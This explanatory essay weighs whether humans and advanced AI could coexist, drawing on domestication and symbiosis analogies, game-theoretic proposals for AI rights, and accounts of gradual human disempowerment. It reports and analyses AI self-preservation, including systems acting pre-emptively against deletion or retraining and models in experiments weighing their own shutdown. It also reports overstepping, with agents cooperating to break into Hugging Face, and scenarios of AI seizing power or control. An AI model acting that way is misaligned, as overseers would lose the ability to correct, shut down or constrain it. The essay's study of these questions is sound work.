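Measured by total weight, the most successful animals are the ones people keep. Farmed pigs alone weigh as much as all the world's whales, seals, dolphins and sea otters. If surviving and multiplying were all that mattered, domestication would be very good for animals, and some defenders of coexistence would accept it for humans. They point to the Bengal cat, which no longer has to spend energy looking for food. A machine that "farmed" us in this way might let us flourish more than we could on our own.

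Domestication counts as domination because the owner decides where the animal lives and whether it breeds, and an animal with so little say is not a partner. This is true even though a Bengal cat may well have a better life than a wildcat, and a well-kept human would not necessarily be miserable.

Cattle are also a more typical case than cats. They make up most of the domesticated mammals by weight, and people keep most of them for meat or milk. Breeders decide which traits to favour. A machine that kept people for some purpose might likewise favour the people who served it best, and over a few generations that could change what people are like.

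Usefulness can also end. When Samuel Butler compared humanity's future under machines to the life of horses and dogs, horses pulled most things on land. American farms still had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work. Farmers bred fewer horses because they needed fewer, not because they had turned against them. Dogs fared better because people like them for reasons that have little to do with work.

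James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, thought living things would remain useful to machines for much longer. According to that hypothesis, life and its surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted electronic beings that would think thousands of times faster than people and might regard us much as we regard plants. He still expected them to preserve organic life, because living things help keep the planet cool and overheating would endanger the machines as well as us.

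If Lovelock is right, machines have a good reason to look after forests and ocean algae, which help cool the planet. This is a weak reason to look after humans, who do little to cool it and currently cause much of its warming. A machine might also find another way to cool the planet, or build computers that can tolerate more heat.

### When two organisms become one

Separate species can also merge into a new kind of organism. Biologists call this *symbiogenesis*, and the best-known case is the origin of complex cells. According to *Our Eukaryotic Moment* (Rao, 2026), a single-celled organism called an archaeon entered a permanent partnership about two billion years ago with a bacterium that was unusually good at producing energy. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that supplies most of its energy. All animals and plants today are made of cells descended from that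 partnership.

In September 2026 the Santa Fe Institute, an American centre for research on complex systems, held a two-day working group on whether people should think about AI in terms of symbiosis. According to the institute's November report on the meeting, *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* (2026), the organisers wanted an alternative to the usual stories of AI as either a master or a tool. One of them, the sociologist James Evans, suggested that AI "in some sense becomes part of us". The group had not yet published its position paper when the report appeared.

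Google paid for part of the meeting, and two of the four organisers work there. Because Google sells AI, it has an interest in a theory that makes deep dependence on AI sound like the natural next stage of life, though that doesn't make the theory wrong.

One of the two Google organisers was Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who also led the *Computational Life* experiment. He has argued, most fully in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, that life became complex largely through repeated mergers and that AI continues the process. On this view, people and their technology already form one larger system, since a modern city could not feed itself without machines and the machines need people to maintain them. A contest between humans and AI would make no more sense than a contest between your heart and your lungs. But parts of one body can still come into conflict, as they do in cancer, and we can't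 infer from mutual dependence which part will be in charge.

### Humans and AI as a single individual

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg made the case more exactly in *PNAS* in 2025. They asked whether humans and AI could become one "evolutionary individual", a unit that natural selection favours or eliminates as a whole. Your body is such a unit because its cells live or die together and pass on their genes through your children instead of each founding its own line.

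Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of a similar union, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). AI already influences who finds a partner or gets a job. People train AI systems, which then change how people behave. Someone who relies on AI for memory and decisions may find it hard to manage without it. In the union they imagine, humans would provide energy and reproduction while AI handled information.

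Dependence alone would not be enough to create a new organism, since people also depend on language and tools without forming one with them. Natural selection could act on human–AI pairs only if the pairs had offspring that resembled them. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) proposed meeting this condition simply by copying the algorithms in parents' AI devices into their children's devices. If one family's assistant were much better than others at spotting illness early, its owners would raise more healthy children, each child would inherit a copy, and the combination of family and assistant would spread.

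Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes three routes:

- AI systems last for a long time and improve through retraining, but do not reproduce. They change the conditions under which humans evolve, as a new climate would. Present language models broadly fit this description.
- AI systems reproduce and evolve in their own right, then form partnerships with humans. The two sides may develop conflicting interests, so something has to punish or exclude partners that cheat.
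- Children inherit AI systems from their parents as a normal part of growing up, so that the human–AI pair has descendants of its own.

Only the second and third would produce a new individual in Rainey's sense. The third looks slow, since a human generation takes 25 years or more and natural selection usually needs many generations. Developers replace AI systems every few months, so AI would have changed beyond recognition before selection among families had much effect.

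Companies could evolve with AI faster than human populations could. Firms already vary and compete, but they do not normally have offspring. Rainey suggests that AI could change this if a firm stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system. Someone could copy the system to a new city, where it would recruit staff and run a business much like the parent firm. If markets favoured the firms that copied themselves most reliably, they would be selecting combinations of people and AI, and this selection would not have to wait for children to grow up. Rainey expects that such firms would hire, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines. This sounds much like domestication, although staff could presumably resign as long as there were other places to work.

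### What became of the mitochondrion

The ancient merger left its partners unequal. A free-living bacterium commonly has thousands of genes, but a human mitochondrion has only 37. Just 13 of those code for proteins, and the cell's nucleus holds the genes for the thousand or so other proteins the mitochondrion needs. The mitochondrion can no longer live outside the cell. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, units that depend fully on one another usually lose the ability to exist alone.

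In Rainey's account, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium came to supply its energy. He thinks humans could likewise become an essential but subordinate part of a merger with AI. Evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that the party that starts a merger will control the result. Natural selection would favour whichever arrangement left the most descendants, and the AI might be the part best placed to coordinate the whole.

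Rainey argues that AI's human origin would give us no protection, though some people find it reassuring. His example of an offshoot harming its source is transmissible cancer. A tumour normally dies with the animal it grew in, but in Tasmanian devils, dogs and some shellfish, cancer cells have acquired the ability to pass from one animal to another and now evolve as separate lineages that harm their hosts.

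Hochberg is more relaxed about such a change. In the Max Planck Institute's summary, he says it would not be "necessarily threatening", since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. That is a fair description of the cell, but for a person it matters who loses the autonomy. If AI made the important decisions in a merged system, humans would have lost their autonomy, and the system's stability would make it harder for them to leave.

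The bacterium that became the mitochondrion did very well by some measures. Its descendants are in the cells of almost every animal and plant, and many of its genes survive in the nucleus. Human civilisation might last in a similar way, with machines carrying on our languages and sciences while living people decided very little. Some people might be content with that, but it would not be a partnership.

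### Loose comparisons

The biologist PZ Myers (2026), in *Biology don't care*, complains that AI enthusiasts use the concepts of evolutionary biology in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way". The Santa Fe Institute's account of its working group illustrates the problem, because it gives the origin of multicellular life as an example of symbiogenesis. Rainey separates the two because the cells that form a body are close relatives, whereas the microbes that merged to form the complex cell came from different lineages. Relatives share genes, which gives them a reason to cooperate that unrelated partners lack. People and AI systems share no genes, so the multicellular body is a misleading model for their relationship.

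Rao points out that even in the standard example, biologists still disagree about whether the mitochondrion arrived early or late in the development of the complex cell. They know even less about how the nucleus arose. The picture of one microbe becoming the government and the other the power station is therefore a simplification and a weak basis for a forecast.

A merger in the evolutionary sense would also not necessarily produce a single mind. Shi (2026) argues in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* that a human–AI pair could have some properties of an evolutionary individual and still need further organisation to count as one thinker. People in such a union might keep their own opinions and object to what the rest of it did.

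Microbes cannot foresee where a partnership will lead or negotiate its terms, but people can pass laws about what AI systems may copy or inherit, and can keep the skills and institutions they would need to manage without AI. According to the Max Planck Institute's summary, the outcome will depend less on the technology than on how societies and governments shape the relationship. They would have to notice the transition in time, though, and Rainey warns that it would be hard to recognise because the new component would first appear as an ordinary tool.

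## The case for partnership by bargain and law

Laws about AI usually restrain the people who build or use it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) propose also giving AI systems some legal rights, so that both sides would gain more from peace than from war. Their plan doesn't rely on goodwill. They assume that capable AI systems will often have goals that conflict with what people want, and their argument doesn't depend on whether a machine can suffer. Corporations also have aims that differ from those of the people they deal with, and the law already lets them make contracts, own property and sue.

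### Why each side would strike first

Under present law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it. Suppose the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent. The company will want to delete or retrain the old system, and the police and courts will side with the company. A capable system can foresee this and has a reason to act before it happens. The company has little reason to hesitate, because it gets all the benefit of the replacement but shares the risk of retaliation with everyone else.

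Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game. Each player can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

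Peace is worth 6,000 to the two sides together and war only 2,000. But if humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational parties end up with a result worse for both than one they could have had.

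The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their size. In particular, it assumes that each side would rather defeat a peaceful neighbour than live beside it. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a different game, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. A right not to be deleted is more promising, but it only moves value from humans to AIs. AIs will accept working for humans only if they get more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting. Humans will prefer this arrangement to leaving AIs alone only if they keep more than 3,000. A total of 5,000 can satisfy both. If a one-sided attack wins only 3,999, the total is too small to satisfy both, and no version of the right will keep the peace. AIs would also have reason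 to doubt that humans would go on giving up so much to honour the promise.

### Trade instead of a treaty

Humans and AIs could sign a contract not to attack each other, but nobody could enforce it, because the winner of a war would control whatever courts were left. Salib and Goldstein hope to rely instead on ordinary commerce, with deals small enough for courts to enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. AIs would also need property rights, so that people couldn't just take what they had earned. And they would need a right to sue people who damaged them, because without it the offers they received would be closer to threats.

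In Salib and Goldstein's example, each deal is worth 3 units to each side, while a successful attack yields 5,000. An attack ends the game, but deals can continue, and after 1,667 of them each side has earned 5,001.

If trade is too likely to break off, peace never pays. They leave out the possibility of a break, and say that discounting the future would generally just mean more deals before peace pays. Let δ be the chance, after each deal, that there will be another. The expected value of all the deals is then 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, peace pays only if the chance of trade breaking off within a year is less than about 20 per cent. With thousands of deals a day the condition is easy to meet, so the argument works best in an economy where people and AIs trade constantly.

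Even then, AIs that expect an attack still do better by attacking, since they would get 1,000 instead of nothing. The prisoner's dilemma is now an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers peace as long as it trusts the other to keep it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes the same two stable outcomes, one peaceful and one violent.

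Salib and Goldstein's numbers allow us to work out how much trust peace needs. Let *T* be the value to an AI of all future trade, and *q* the chance it gives to a human attack. Attacking is worth 1,000*q* + 5,000(1 − *q*), and trading is worth *T*(1 − *q*), so trading is better when

*q* < (*T* − 5,000)/(*T* − 4,000)

If *T* is 6,000, the AI will keep the peace only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50 per cent, but if *T* is 14,000, it will do so even if it thinks the chance is nearly 90 per cent. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant rights early, while people can still easily control the systems that receive them. People could have taken everything those systems produced, so giving up a share would be a believable sign that people meant to go on trading.

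There is some evidence that trade promotes peace between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The evidence about countries is more mixed. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In none of these cases, though, could one side have replaced the other's workers with copies of its own workers.

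The Portuguese Inquisition is a less encouraging case, which Salib and Goldstein mention to show why traders need protection from violence. The inquisitors seized the assets of rich merchants of Jewish descent, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal. The country lost valuable trade, but the Inquisition kept the money. Gains from trade restrain an attacker only if the attacker would lose them. The AI company that shares the risk of retaliation with everyone else is in a similar position to the inquisitors.

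### Rights for machines that may grow stronger

Salib and Goldstein's argument covers the wide range of AIs between those so weak that people can always switch them off and those so strong that they could defeat everyone without losses. People don't need a bargain with the weakest, and the strongest have no reason to accept one. The argument also requires that nobody know when trade will end. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, each would want to attack just before it. Each would foresee this and want to attack earlier still, until peace no longer made sense even at the start. An AI that expected to be invincible by a certain date would foresee such an end.

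Both sides must also expect to do better from a bargain than from war. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than that. But they may disagree about the odds. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AI, because AI's abilities are hard to measure and its workings hard to interpret. If each side believed it had a 65 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 52 per cent from war, and no division could give both that much.

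Trade could upset the balance. An AI might use its earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence until it no longer needed peace. In the game, an attack always wins 5,000, but if trade made the world richer, there would be more to seize. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI that improved itself without human oversight, or invested in weapons, could lose money or permission to trade. They would give AIs no right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or hide their activities from inspectors. They also suggest building a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack, since this would hurt AIs much more than people.

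A court can fine an AI only if it knows which AI to fine. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others admits responsibility. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own and AIs would run, using a digital certificate to approve every contract and payment. The AIs in charge would need the company's money to pay for computing power, so they would share control only with AIs whose goals matched theirs. A fine would then fall on the systems that could have prevented the harm. How well the company protected an AI's earnings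 would depend on how much its human owners could take out.

*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give AIs inalienable ownership of their own weights, the numbers that training produces, and of the computing resources they need to exist. It is unclear whether people could then still switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights conflict all the time and that the law could settle conflicts between people and AIs in similar ways. This seems legally reasonable, since states that recognise a right to liberty still imprison people. But the bargain works by reassuring AIs, and a right reassures them less if people can set it aside whenever they are frightened enough.

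### Comparative advantage and its limit

Peace through trade lasts only while people have something to sell. They might still have something to sell even if machines were better at every job, because people could have a *comparative advantage* in some jobs. Someone has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less other work to do it than somebody else would.

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or make 20 repairs in an hour, and a person can write one report or make one repair. The AI is much faster at both, but in the time it takes to make a repair it could write five reports, while the person could write only one. Both gain if the person makes the repairs and the AI gives the person between one and five reports for each.

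If each repair is traded for three reports, 20 people who work for an hour make 20 repairs and receive 60 reports. They could have written only 20 themselves in that time, so they gain 40. The AI uses the hour it has saved to write 100 reports and keeps 40 after the trade. It would have had none if it had made the repairs itself, so it also gains 40.

An AI would hire people for work it can do better itself only if its own capacity to work is scarce. AIs can copy themselves, so Salib and Goldstein expect the shortage to be of chips or electricity, not time. They imagine an AI that cares only about finding prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers better than people can, but it hires people to do it in exchange for something like a vaccine formula, because it would rather use its chips to look for primes.

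Greater ability doesn't necessarily end the trade. If the AI could write 1,000 reports an hour but still make only 20 repairs, it would trade up to 50 reports for a repair. But if it still wrote 100 reports an hour and learned to make 100 repairs, it would give up one report for each repair it made, just as the person does, and neither would gain from trading. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could stop AIs from getting better at some jobs that humans do best. They admit that people would then also lose whatever the better machines could have done for them.

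The more serious limit is that people use resources. Suppose the food, land and energy that sustain a person for an hour could instead run an AI that makes 10 reports. The person's hour produces one repair, which is worth at most five reports to the AI. An AI that cared only about output would therefore gain at least five reports an hour by replacing the person. It could do this legally by outbidding the person for those resources, since it could offer up to 10 reports for them and the person could earn no more than five.

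People who owned enough land and power stations could refuse to sell, or live comfortably on the rent. But they would depend on courts and police to protect their property, and an AI strong enough to ignore the courts would gain by taking it.

Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit, saying that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They are more hopeful about an AI short of chips, because people don't need advanced chips to stay alive. They also say a very capable AI might end an energy shortage by helping to build fusion reactors. But chips run on electricity, and an AI that made them plentiful might then run short of power, or of land on which to generate it. Whether trade protects people depends on which resource is scarcest, and that may be one they need to survive.

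### Respect before it is needed

If self-interest stops protecting people, they might hope that machines will want to treat them well. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, think this depends on how people treat AI now. They discuss an AI that might become a "subject", which acts on its own intentions, reasons about right and wrong, has a lasting identity and knows its own thoughts directly. Outsiders can't check the last condition, so they would have to judge from behaviour. Mossakowski and Grass argue that using such a being for other people's purposes would be wrong, and that trying to control it forever would probably provoke a rebellion.

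Mossakowski and Grass propose "autonomy-supporting parenting". Developers would start with strong guidance and gradually hand over decisions, beginning in limited areas, as the AI showed that it was cooperative. They would consider its preferences when training it, negotiate with it about its guiding principles, and discuss a shutdown with it instead of just announcing one. Mossakowski and Grass predict that AI systems raised this way would deceive people less and exploit fewer loopholes in their training. The prediction is testable, but their first practical insights come from correspondence with Cade, an AI agent built on Claude that emailed them after they released an early version of the paper. Such emails may provide ideas, but they can't show that the method works.

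One weakness of the comparison with children is that children are born with a capacity for affection and grow up among stronger adults. A machine with bad aims could cooperate for as long as doing so brought it more authority. Mossakowski and Grass admit that giving up control is risky, but think that keeping it is riskier. They also say that a peace based on mutual concern would require each side to know what the other wanted, believe that the other was trying to help, and be able to detect and answer betrayal. By their account, AI development today meets none of these conditions.

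They take the idea that rebellion is a danger partly from the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig. In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, Totschnig (2025) argues that a machine could come to see humans as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate them for that reason. This danger is in addition to the one that has worried most writers on AI risk, that a machine might carry out its assigned objective in a disastrous way. If humans and the machine could each destroy the other, war might break out even though both would have preferred peace. The search for ways to control the machine, which is meant to prevent a catastrophe, might then cause one.

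According to Mossakowski and Grass, Totschnig thinks people should surrender in advance if the machine is reasonably likely to have cooperative motives. They find this far too pessimistic, and point out that his game gives each side only one move, whereas people could show over many years that they are willing to cooperate. Surrender might well prevent a war, but people would then have a say in their future only if the machine chose to give them one, so it would be a very uncertain route to partnership.

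The historian Dagomar Degroot reaches a similar view through a comparison with colonialism. In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* (2026), he argues that exploiting increasingly capable machines has disturbing echoes of empire, even if machines never think as people do. He wants humanity to align itself with the needs of AI as well as aligning AI with human needs, and believes this could give people a bright future beside more capable minds. An important difference from colonialism is that colonised peoples had needs of their own before the colonisers arrived, while whatever needs an AI has come largely from its training. Developers who decide to respect those needs have therefore also helped to create them.

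### Suleyman's objection

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, thinks such respect could backfire. He called protecting the welfare of AI models "very dangerous" (*Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, TechSpot, 2026). He argues that if developers tell models in training that their welfare matters, the models will become very hard to control. He also says that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer (*Can AI 'feel' pain?*, *Business Standard*, 2026). If he is right about that, developers would be taking this risk without benefiting anyone.

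A model wouldn't have to be conscious for this to happen. Tice, Radmard and colleagues found that text about AI in a model's training data can affect its choices. A model trained on thousands of documents about its right to protection might likewise learn to resist its operators. But their experiment did not test claims about AI welfare, so it makes Suleyman's fear plausible without confirming it. Mossakowski and Grass would reply that strict control is what makes a capable AI rebel. Nobody has yet tested the two predictions against each other on systems that could escape control.

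Suleyman's objection has less force against Salib and Goldstein, who also advise against basing AI rights on welfare. They think it is too hard to know what would be good or bad for an AI, and that people have a poor record of granting rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice. But their plan needs AIs that want something for themselves, because a fine can't deter a system that doesn't care about losing money or computing time.

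Developers currently can't choose an AI's aims precisely enough to reliably build a capable system that wants nothing for itself, though that would be simpler and safer than bargaining with one that does. Telling an AI that its welfare doesn't matter would not remove an aim it had already acquired by accident, and bargaining with it might then be better than fighting it. But developers who prepare for such a bargain by teaching AIs to value their own interests could make it more likely that they will need one.

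### What makes AI agents cooperate

The case for bargaining assumes that AIs will respond to incentives, and the case for respect assumes that they can come to care about others. Perrault and Wilder looked for both in experiments published in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026). They told three AI models to imagine a platform where each running copy of a model earned credits by doing tasks and paid 10 credits a round for upkeep. A copy whose balance fell below zero would be shut down permanently. The model then chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another AI. Perrault and Wilder varied what they told the model about the other AI and who would learn of its choice.

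OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 valued another AI's credits as highly as its own if that AI was a "continuation" or "fork" of itself or had similar goals, and valued other AIs' credits less. It was often willing to be shut down if its continuation would get 10,000 extra credits, but almost never if a fork would, even though the two descriptions differed only in that one word. The model became more generous with credits when future partners could see its choices, but no more willing to be shut down. GLM 5.3 behaved in a broadly similar way.

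Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost everyone. It valued other AIs' credits as highly as its own, gave up tasks it preferred and accepted its own shutdown to keep another AI running. Making its choices public had little effect on them, so it probably wasn't trying to earn a good reputation. The main exception was an AI that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let the platform shut that AI down.

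None of the partners was human, so the experiments don't directly show whether people would be treated the same way. GPT Sol's response to publicity fits Salib and Goldstein's hopes, because people can also keep records and refuse to deal with cheats. But its special concern for its own continuation would exclude humans, although some might qualify as partners with similar goals. Fable's generosity looks more likely to extend to people. Its treatment of the video-game player is less reassuring, because people spend a lot of time and money on video games, and a partnership would have to survive a machine's disapproval of how they use their share.

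Perrault and Wilder warn that small changes in wording can greatly alter what these models do, and that the models may recognise the platform as a test. GLM 5.3 mentioned that it might be in a test in 19 per cent of its ordinary responses. Perrault and Wilder expect later models to have more stable dispositions, because companies will want agents that deal predictably with others.

Cooperation among AIs could also work against people, as it did when OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. *Against Coercion* argues that AIs would value a shared legal order partly because it would protect them from one another. That gives an AI surrounded by rivals a good reason to support human courts, but an AI that could rely on thousands of copies of itself would need those courts much less.

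## How people could lose control without a machine revolt

People could lose control even if no AI system had aims of its own and each one did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen. Companies, governments and individuals would hand work and decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better, until people had little influence over their world. Nobody would have planned this, and there would be no attack to resist. People also couldn't bargain with the AI systems, because those systems would not want anything.

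### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through voting, strikes and boycotts, but more because no economy, culture or state has ever been able to run without people. A government that starves its population, for example, soon runs short of soldiers and taxpayers. This dependence has always protected people, so we hardly notice it.

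In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and for over a century about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour. You can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want your money, and you have money mostly because somebody wants your work. If AI does that work for less, you lose your wage, and companies have one less reason to care what you want to buy.

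A manager who would rather keep the staff may not be able to afford to. A firm whose employees check every purchase will lose business to one that lets AI buy in seconds. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, and AI carries few of these costs. Young people who expect AI to take over a profession have little reason to spend ten years training for it, so employers will need AI there even sooner. Workers may get no warning from their wages. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last human tasks.

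Culture has depended on people in a similar way. Recipes, songs and religions spread from person to person, and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That dependence weakens once AI systems can write, recommend and read most of what circulates. Microsoft's Bing chatbot provided a small example in 2023, when it sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and now a few lines of prompting can bring out Sydney in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but the character spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

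People might lose control without feeling any loss. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences but whose cultures have little influence on the states they live in. Humans could likewise have more songs and films than ever but hardly any effect on how their culture changes.

A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on their neighbours can't be sure they will obey. Machines that always followed orders would remove that doubt, so in this situation they would be more dangerous to the public than unreliable ones.

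### A state that lives on AI taxes

A government might raise 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and spending and the rest from companies. If one worker in ten stopped working in protest, the government would lose about 8 per cent of its revenue, and some trains and hospitals would stop running.

Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. The government now raises 300 billion in taxes, 270 billion from AI companies and 30 billion from people. The same protest costs it 1 per cent of its revenue, and the trains keep running. But if a company that pays a third of the AI taxes threatens to move abroad, the government could lose 90 billion, or 30 per cent. Even ministers who wish their citizens well may therefore respond to the company first.

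Governments also have less to gain from spending money on citizens. According to Kulveit and colleagues, states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A government that taxes wages gets back some of what it spends on schools, but in the new economy it gets back almost nothing, so schools have to compete for funding with every other good cause.

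To replace lost wages, the government might pay every citizen an income out of the AI taxes. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on the government for money, whereas the government used to depend on them for taxes. Their strikes would have no noticeable effect, and if machines did most of the policing, the government would need few officers willing to act against a crowd.

States that live mainly on oil, which political scientists call *rentier states*, are the nearest precedent. They tax people lightly, buy the loyalty of the army and the rich, and can ignore nearly everyone else. But oil money doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. It also still needs Norwegians to do nearly all its work, so we can learn only a little from it about a country that doesn't need its people.

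### Votes, shares and warnings

People in such a country could still vote, and votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. Pensioners do fairly well in most rich democracies, largely because politicians fear losing their votes. However, workers who expect to grow old and officials with elderly parents also have personal reasons to support pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue but matter less. Ministers would ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law meant, so voters would be choosing between people who no longer made many of the decisions.

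Owning shares may not protect people's power either, even though shareholders don't have to work to keep their shares. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The example is only partly alarming, because the aristocrats lost power to other people and many of them stayed rich.

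Owners could lose influence without losing money. For example, two owners each start with 100 million and reinvest all their profits. One approves every investment personally and earns 10 per cent a year, while the other lets AI decide everything and earns 20 per cent. After 40 years the careful owner has about 4.5 billion, but that is only 3 per cent of what the two own together. The other owner has the rest, but AI makes all the decisions about it. A law could require human approval for large investments, but a country that passed one might fall behind countries without one in the same way.

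People could lose control even if AI systems that cared about them warned them in time, because warnings would help only if the problem were ignorance. An honest AI adviser might tell a bank that dismissing its last human loan officers would raise profits, but that if every bank did so, people would lose control over who gets credit. The bank could believe both statements and still dismiss the officers, because keeping them would achieve little unless other banks did the same.

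Advice could also help banks or governments agree on limits that none of them would adopt alone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest better forecasting and AI delegates that would bargain on people's behalf. Citizens who relied on such delegates would depend on AI to tell them whether they still controlled it. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but they say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

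In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that this story leaves out politics. He thinks its feedback only makes things worse, as though people would watch themselves lose power and do nothing. He expects them to organise and resist, perhaps well before AI can replace them, because people act on what they expect to happen.

Some resistance has already begun. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. Many of the opponents may mind the electricity bills more than the loss of human control, but Jedlička is probably right that the process won't be smooth. His objection is strongest for the next few years, while companies and governments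 still need people who could refuse to cooperate. It gets weaker as that need shrinks, so people would have to resist while AI still seemed to be doing them mostly good.

### The handover debate of November 2026

Some people who build AI expect humanity to give up control knowingly. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a big AI laboratory. He told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed. He thought it was at least better than everybody dying, which he feared most.

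As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, the essayist Scott Alexander distinguishes *handoverism* from the more extreme *successionism*. Successionism holds that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at our expense. Handoverism puts human interests first, but holds that AI systems might serve those interests best if they were in charge. Alexander finds handoverism plausible and says almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism. If people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would be willing to tell it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

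Supporters of giving AI control often begin with driverless cars, according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), a report for the news site Axios. They argue that if the cars prove safer than human drivers, people should drive less. By the same reasoning, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, withholding control from it would be irrational or even unethical.

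This is a good argument for driverless cars because their makers can count crashes over millions of journeys, and a city can take the cars off the road if they crash too often. An AI that ruled the world would have no such record, and if it really ruled, people couldn't remove it. Teslo asks how anybody could establish that it was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have consented. She estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of the view, and that it is more common among people in core roles inside them. She had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote the essay, so her estimate is an impression rather than a survey, and it includes people who are resigned to the idea as well as those who are enthusiastic about it.

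Mills's report, published on 25 November, was mainly about Anthropic. Unnamed sources familiar with discussions inside the company told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

She also collected public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview, he said that people would want to hand decisions to AI where lives were at stake, though society would need time to adapt. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people. But he also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

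Amodei replied in a post the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that handing governance to AI would be "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He said he had mixed views on whether AI should carry out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he treated as a separate question. He also said that AI that builds the next AI systems too autonomously might need limits. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

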